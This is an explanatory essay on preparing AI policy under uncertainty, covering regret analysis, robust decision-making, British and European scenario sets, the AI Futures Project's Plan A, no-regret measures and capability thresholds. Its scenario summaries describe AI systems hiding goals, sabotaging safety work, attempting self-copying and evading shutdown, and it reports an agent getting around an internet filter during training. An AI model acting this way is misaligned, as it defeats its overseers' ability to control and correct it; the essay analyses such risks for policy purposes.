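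But suppose restrictions do last, and power stays concentrated long after the fear has passed, so the harm from restricting when AI is ordinary is 60 instead of 30. Restricting is then the best policy only if p is above about 58 percent, and preparing is the best choice under the regret rule. Whether the right number is 10, 30 or 60 depends more on how legislators write the law, and on whether courts and voters can still end it, than on how AI behaves.

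## How can one prepare without betting on one future?

A government that doesn't know which future is coming can use scenario planning, which means writing a few contrasting stories about the future and asking how each policy would fare in all of them. Planners expect every story to be wrong in its details, and use them together to find where a policy would fail. AI 2027 differs in that it tells mainly one story, which its authors hoped would prove accurate.

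### Testing a policy in many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed a computer-based version of this called robust decision-making. They worked at RAND, an American research organisation, and designed the method for what they call deep uncertainty, where analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them. People who argue about AI disagree about all three.

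An analyst who relies on forecasts first settles on the most likely future and then looks for the best policy for it. If the people involved can't agree on a forecast, the work may stop there. If they agree and are wrong, the policy may fail. Lempert and his co-authors start from the policies instead:

1. List the uncertainties that planners can't control, the actions they could take, and the standards by which different people would judge the results.
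2. Combine the uncertainties in different ways to build contrasting futures. A computer can produce anything from hundreds to millions of them.
3. Run each policy through all the futures.
4. Find the futures where it does much worse than another policy would have done.
5. Revise the policy to deal with those failures, and test it again.

The aim is a robust policy, which does reasonably well in most futures even if it is the best in none.

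Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They tried fixed policies, ranging from keeping current policy to a crash effort, and found that none was robust. They then tried setting environmental targets for the next ten years and adjusting policy every year to meet them. After looking for the futures where this did worst, they added a "safety valve" that relaxes the effort if it costs too much. The revised policy did well across a wide range of futures under each of the four sets of values they used to judge it. They also tested it against surprises they had asked colleagues to invent.

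The policy would still fail in a few futures. The analysts described these so that decision-makers could choose whether to pay for extra protection. That choice depends partly on how likely those futures are, so officials still have to judge probabilities. But with this method they don't need the probability of every future, only a rough idea of whether the few that would defeat their plan are likely enough to matter.

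The method is harder to apply to AI. Analysts can put economic growth and pollution into a simple model, but they know much less about how a misaligned system would behave or how governments would respond to it. They also have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and a critic who thinks superintelligence is impossible will object to any set that contains it.

### The danger of a single scenario

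*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, warns that people tend to anchor on a scenario, meaning that their first estimate of a risk influences all their later ones. Anchoring is more likely when planners work from a single scenario. Using several doesn't fully solve the problem, because officials may still fix on one, and a larger set can make it harder to judge which is most likely.

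Montgomery and Nelson's Cold War example supports the planning form of the objection. In 1960, 90 percent of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war assumed a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. They cite the cognitive scientist Nancy Kanwisher, who argued that planning for a surprise attack led to putting nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely. RAND had many scenarios, but most shared the same assumption. A hundred AI scenarios would have the same weakness if they all began with a secret project at one American company.

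An unlikely scenario can teach something useful if the lesson doesn't depend on the scenario happening. In the 2001 exercise Dark Winter, American officials acted out a smallpox attack. They found that hospitals had no spare capacity for a rush of patients, and that state and federal authorities came into conflict. Both problems would matter just as much in a natural epidemic.

### Five British scenarios for 2030

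The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) applies scenario planning to AI. Its five scenarios come from six "critical uncertainties", which are factors that matter a great deal and that nobody can predict well:

- how capable AI becomes
- how widely companies, countries and the public share access to it
- how secure it is, which includes whether AI systems act as intended and stay under human control
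- how much people use it and how much autonomy they give it
- how many workers it replaces
- how far countries cooperate

The office drew up the original scenarios in 2023. It imagined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative. In 2026 the office rewrote the scenarios and made job losses a separate uncertainty.

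The table shows the scores for capability and security, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Capability | Security | How AI misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed and companies give AI little autonomy | 1 | 4 | Agents sometimes surprise people, for example by deleting emails |
| Open Frontier | Progress has slowed, and open models nearly match closed ones | 1 | 2 | Some rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown |
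| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved | 3 | 5 | Earlier dangerous incidents led to better safety methods |
| Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work and replaces many workers | 3 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly all intellectual work | 5 | 1 | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

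Misalignment causes serious harm in two of the five scenarios. In Take-Off, the leading system picks up unintended goals during training, including resisting human control. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but its developers are in a race and dismiss the concern. The office says that, in the years up to 2040, the most extreme result could be a threat to human existence.

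Open Frontier is more surprising because its AI is among the least capable in the set. Operators lose control of some systems through misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread from one agent to another. These systems then coordinate large numbers of copies and become more capable over time. A government that planned for loss of control only in a future with superintelligence would be unprepared for this scenario.

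The office gives no probabilities for its five scenarios, so the two with serious misalignment don't imply a 40 percent chance of it. The only scenario where AI outperforms experts at nearly everything also has the worst possible security, so officials can't use the set to test a policy in a future where extremely capable AI behaves well. The set also has no scenario where AI is about as capable as an average person and badly controlled. A policy could do well in all five scenarios and still fail in one of these missing futures.

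Officials are meant to ask of each scenario whether their plan still works, where it fails, and which actions would help in more than one future. The Government Office for Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care did this, assuming that AI would be highly capable and using only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. This makes sense for officials who want to know how hospitals could use advanced AI. But because the department left out the two slower scenarios, it could not explore what would happen if the health service paid for advances that never came, or if rogue systems of modest ability caused outages.

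### Ten endings from a European institute

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios. They differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and in whether one organisation or many competitors control advanced AI. Each scenario has two possible endings.

In the Plateau scenario, progress slows because developers run out of good training data. A leading company makes one last, very large training run. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, investors leave, and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. In December 2027, a group of researchers removes the model's safeguards without making it less capable, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking. The two futures are identical until mid-2027,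 but a law restricting open models would seem needless in the first and badly overdue in the second.

The Centre for Future Generations goes further than the British office in judging what is likely. It concludes that a future without disruption is improbable, and that people risk losing control of powerful systems if oversight doesn't keep up. Its scenarios also have dates, so events can contradict parts of them early. In the Plateau scenario, progress levels off by late 2026, but METR was finding faster progress at Anthropic at that time. Planners with several scenarios can revise one that has failed and keep using the others, while someone who planned only for a plateau would find it much harder to adapt.

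However, similar warnings in different sets of scenarios are not independent evidence. The Centre for Future Generations sought informal feedback from other groups that write AI scenarios, including the AI Futures Project. If the groups share assumptions, their scenarios may all be wrong for the same reason.

### The case for being specific

The AI Futures Project thinks most AI policy has the opposite problem, because people recommend measures without working out what would happen next. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), it asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, something is probably wrong with the proposal. Such a story doesn't prove the policy is good, but it lets other people check the plan.

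The group found a fault in its own plan this way. Its proposal that the United States and China agree to pause AI development had sounded complete until it tried to write a story in which they do so before AI can outperform the best programmers. The group realised that neither country could reliably check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology, which it now treats as a more urgent priority.

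Another of the group's examples shows the weakness of the method. Some people want to make AI companies legally liable for the harm their systems cause. The AI Futures Project tests this proposal in the world of AI 2027, where a company must either continue with a system that may be misaligned or lose its lead to China. Liability would help little with that choice. But the group accepts that it might work well if the main danger is misuse and courts can still punish a careless company. Whether a policy looks good depends on which story people use to test it, as the planning form of the objection warns.

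The group lists anchoring on one scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of writing one, and says that policies should also work in many other plausible worlds. Its method, scrutiny, tests and improves a particular plan, while scenario planning explores a range of futures. The two methods work best together, because people won't notice that a treaty lacks a means of verification if they consider only vague futures, or that a law is useless in all other futures if they study only one in detail.

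### AI 2040 Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a detailed story about what governments should do. The group calls it Plan A and stresses that it is a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a deal between the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but slowly. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, this is basically an arms control deal, which would give both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe without fearing that the other will race ahead.

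*Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes Plan A as a wish list. Since it isn't a forecast, pointing out that events probably won't happen this way is no criticism of it. Kokotajlo also discusses the most likely alternatives, good and disastrous, in a podcast episode that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. But the conjunction rule applies to plans as well as predictions, so a plan with many necessary steps can easily fail even if each step is likely to succeed. It therefore matters a great deal whether completing only half of Plan A would still help.

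One reader of the announcement doubted an early step in the plan. The reader argued that the plan requires American leaders to accept by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy can't be separated from relations with China, but that most politicians see these as unrelated issues. The reader also thought that a government that accepted this would probably take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out.

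The British scenarios offer a rough way to test the outline of Plan A:

- In Slow Burn, a slowdown would give up little, since progress is slow anyway, but countries would still pay for inspections.
- In Open Frontier, companies in many countries compete to build the best models, so a deal between two governments would leave out many of them.
- In Augmented Growth, countries already have shared safety standards but suspect one another of breaking them, so better ways to check would be valuable even without a slowdown.
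- In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, and a slowdown might protect them from competitors.
- Take-Off is closest to the future that Plan A is meant to prevent. The deal would have to come early, because by 2030 the leading system already controls critical systems and hides its aims.

The slowdown is most valuable in Take-Off and could do harm in Transformation Economy. Research on verification looks useful in more of these futures and doesn't commit anyone to a slowdown. Someone who rejects Plan A as a bet on one future could still support its verification research.

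### Measures that both sides accept

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures for resilience into four groups. They expect three of them to help whatever AI turns out to be, and call these "no regret" policies:

- **Protecting society in general**, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond**, through research on AI risks, more technical expertise in government, and rules that make developers of high-stakes systems disclose more about them.
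- **Direct precautions**, such as early warning systems, defences against known dangers, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers.

Only the remaining group, which includes open release of models and competition between regulators, could backfire if AI is hard to control.

People with very different forecasts about AI can support incident reporting. If AI is an ordinary technology, reports will reveal faulty products and common frauds. If it is hard to control, they could reveal that AI agents at several companies are evading the same kind of restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the existing AI Incident Database relies on news stories, so it misses whatever journalists don't find or don't think worth reporting. Whistleblower protection would help uncover incidents that a company would rather hide, and officials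 with technical expertise could judge how serious a reported incident is.

Barak worries more about misaligned systems than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he proposes similar measures that would be good in most cases. He puts research on safety and alignment first, because it reduces the risk of losing control of AI and would let public bodies trust AI enough to use it to oversee the government. He also wants stronger defences against hacking and engineered viruses, laws that stop officials from using AI for surveillance or to seize power, and a better understanding of current AI among officials, academics and journalists.

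Even these measures can have drawbacks. If Nielsen is right that alignment research speeds up AI development, such research is not a "no regret" policy. Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Barak thinks it could be dangerous for AI companies to keep no record of how customers use very powerful models. He would let AI monitors, but not people, read the records under strict rules. Somebody who distrusts the companies may not accept that. A measure can do well in every future by one person's values and badly by another's, which is why Lempert and colleagues judged their policies by several sets of values.

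A more serious problem is that most of these measures only provide information. An early warning system doesn't stop a dangerous training run, and in Take-Off people receive warnings but explain them away. In the worst case, the shared measures will be enough only if somebody acts on what they reveal.

### Commitments that depend on evidence

One way to prepare is to decide in advance what evidence would lead to stronger action. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends policies with built-in ways to change as circumstances change, like the safety valve. For AI, a company or government might promise to stop training a model if it can do a certain dangerous thing. People who disagree about whether this will ever happen can still agree on the promise, since the sceptics expect that nobody will have to act on it.

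AI companies already set capability thresholds of this kind. They test their models for dangerous abilities and commit to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI first treated a new model as "High" for hacking ability in February 2026, as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model at the "Critical" level on 1 September. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

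Reaching the threshold therefore changed what the public could do with Astra, but it didn't prevent the release. That is a sensible response to the risk of misuse, but it does less to address loss of control, because a misaligned system can do damage inside the company before any customer uses it, as the July attack showed. Barak calls internal use and national security the riskiest uses of AI, and thinks failures there are more likely to go unnoticed than in a product that millions of people can examine.

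In 2026 companies also paused work after things went wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

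These pauses are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up time and money when they see a danger. The response in September was also much quicker than the one in the summer, when OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks. But the companies stopped only after their systems had misbehaved, and they decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. A government that relied on such pauses would be assuming that the first serious failure will be visible and small enough to survive.

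"Pause" can also mean very different things, and Barak's examples include a halt to training larger models, to all research that makes AI more capable, or to the use of existing models. If companies stop training but keep selling, they may compete even harder for customers before the pause ends. Countries may do as much research as they can just below a threshold set by treaty. Barak also thinks developers might be able to disguise training as ordinary use of a model, which is another reason to work on verification.

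### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but it removed the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one company stops and an equally capable rival continues, the world gets the same dangerous system slightly later, perhaps from less careful people. Anthropic's pause in August shows that a company can stop some of its work without a general pledge to do so. But under the new policy, the company is least likely to pause when competition is closest, which is when everyone has the strongest incentive to take risks. In Take-Off, developers dismiss their safety concerns under this competitive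 pressure.

The change doesn't show that commitments based on evidence are useless, but a company can rewrite a promise it made only to itself. A law or treaty that applied to all the leading developers would remove most of the disadvantage of stopping. It would also be coercive, so Narayanan and Kapoor would ask for a justification that sceptics could accept. A threshold agreed in advance might meet that demand better than a forecast, provided sceptics agree that it measures something dangerous.

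### How early a warning has to come

The invented example with three policies shows how much depends on timing. There, restricting AI from the start gave −20 if AI was hard to control and −30 if it was ordinary, while preparing gave −60 and −5. Suppose a government prepares now and restricts AI only if it gets a warning. If AI is hard to control and the warning comes in time, the result is −30, slightly worse than restricting from the start because some dangerous systems already exist. If the warning comes too late, the result is −60. When the chance of a timely warning is q, the average is

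−30q − 60(1 − q) = −60 + 30q.

Suppose the policy's result is −6 if AI is ordinary, slightly worse than preparing alone because of an occasional false alarm. If the chance of a timely warning is 80 percent, the policy's largest regret is 16, compared with 30 for restricting from the start. If the chance is 20 percent, its largest regret is 34, so the regret rule favors restricting from the start. The two options have the same largest regret when the chance is one in three.

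People who expect bounded failures, as Barak does, can reasonably wait for evidence, because they expect AI systems to misbehave visibly before becoming too powerful to stop. Someone who expects a future like Take-Off should trust such warnings much less, because in that scenario the system hides its aims, so each incident looks isolated and each repair seems to work. The Government Office for Science asks officials to consider what they would do if safety checks failed because nobody could test a general-purpose system in all its possible uses.

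One way to get an earlier warning is to watch for what a system can do instead of waiting for it to misbehave. For example, a government might require new safeguards once AI does most of a company's AI research. But AI could also cross a threshold like this in a future where it is very capable and behaves well, so earlier warnings are likely to mean more false alarms. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm the response to each one does. A three-month delay that ends automatically does much less harm than a licensing system that nobody can repeal.

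The response also has to be ready when the warning comes. If a government starts drafting a law or developing verification technology only after a threshold is crossed, even an early warning may come too late. It could instead pass a law now that takes effect only at the threshold, and rehearse a shutdown with the companies in advance. If AI remains an ordinary technology, the law might never take effect, and the government would mainly have lost the time spent writing it and rehearsing.
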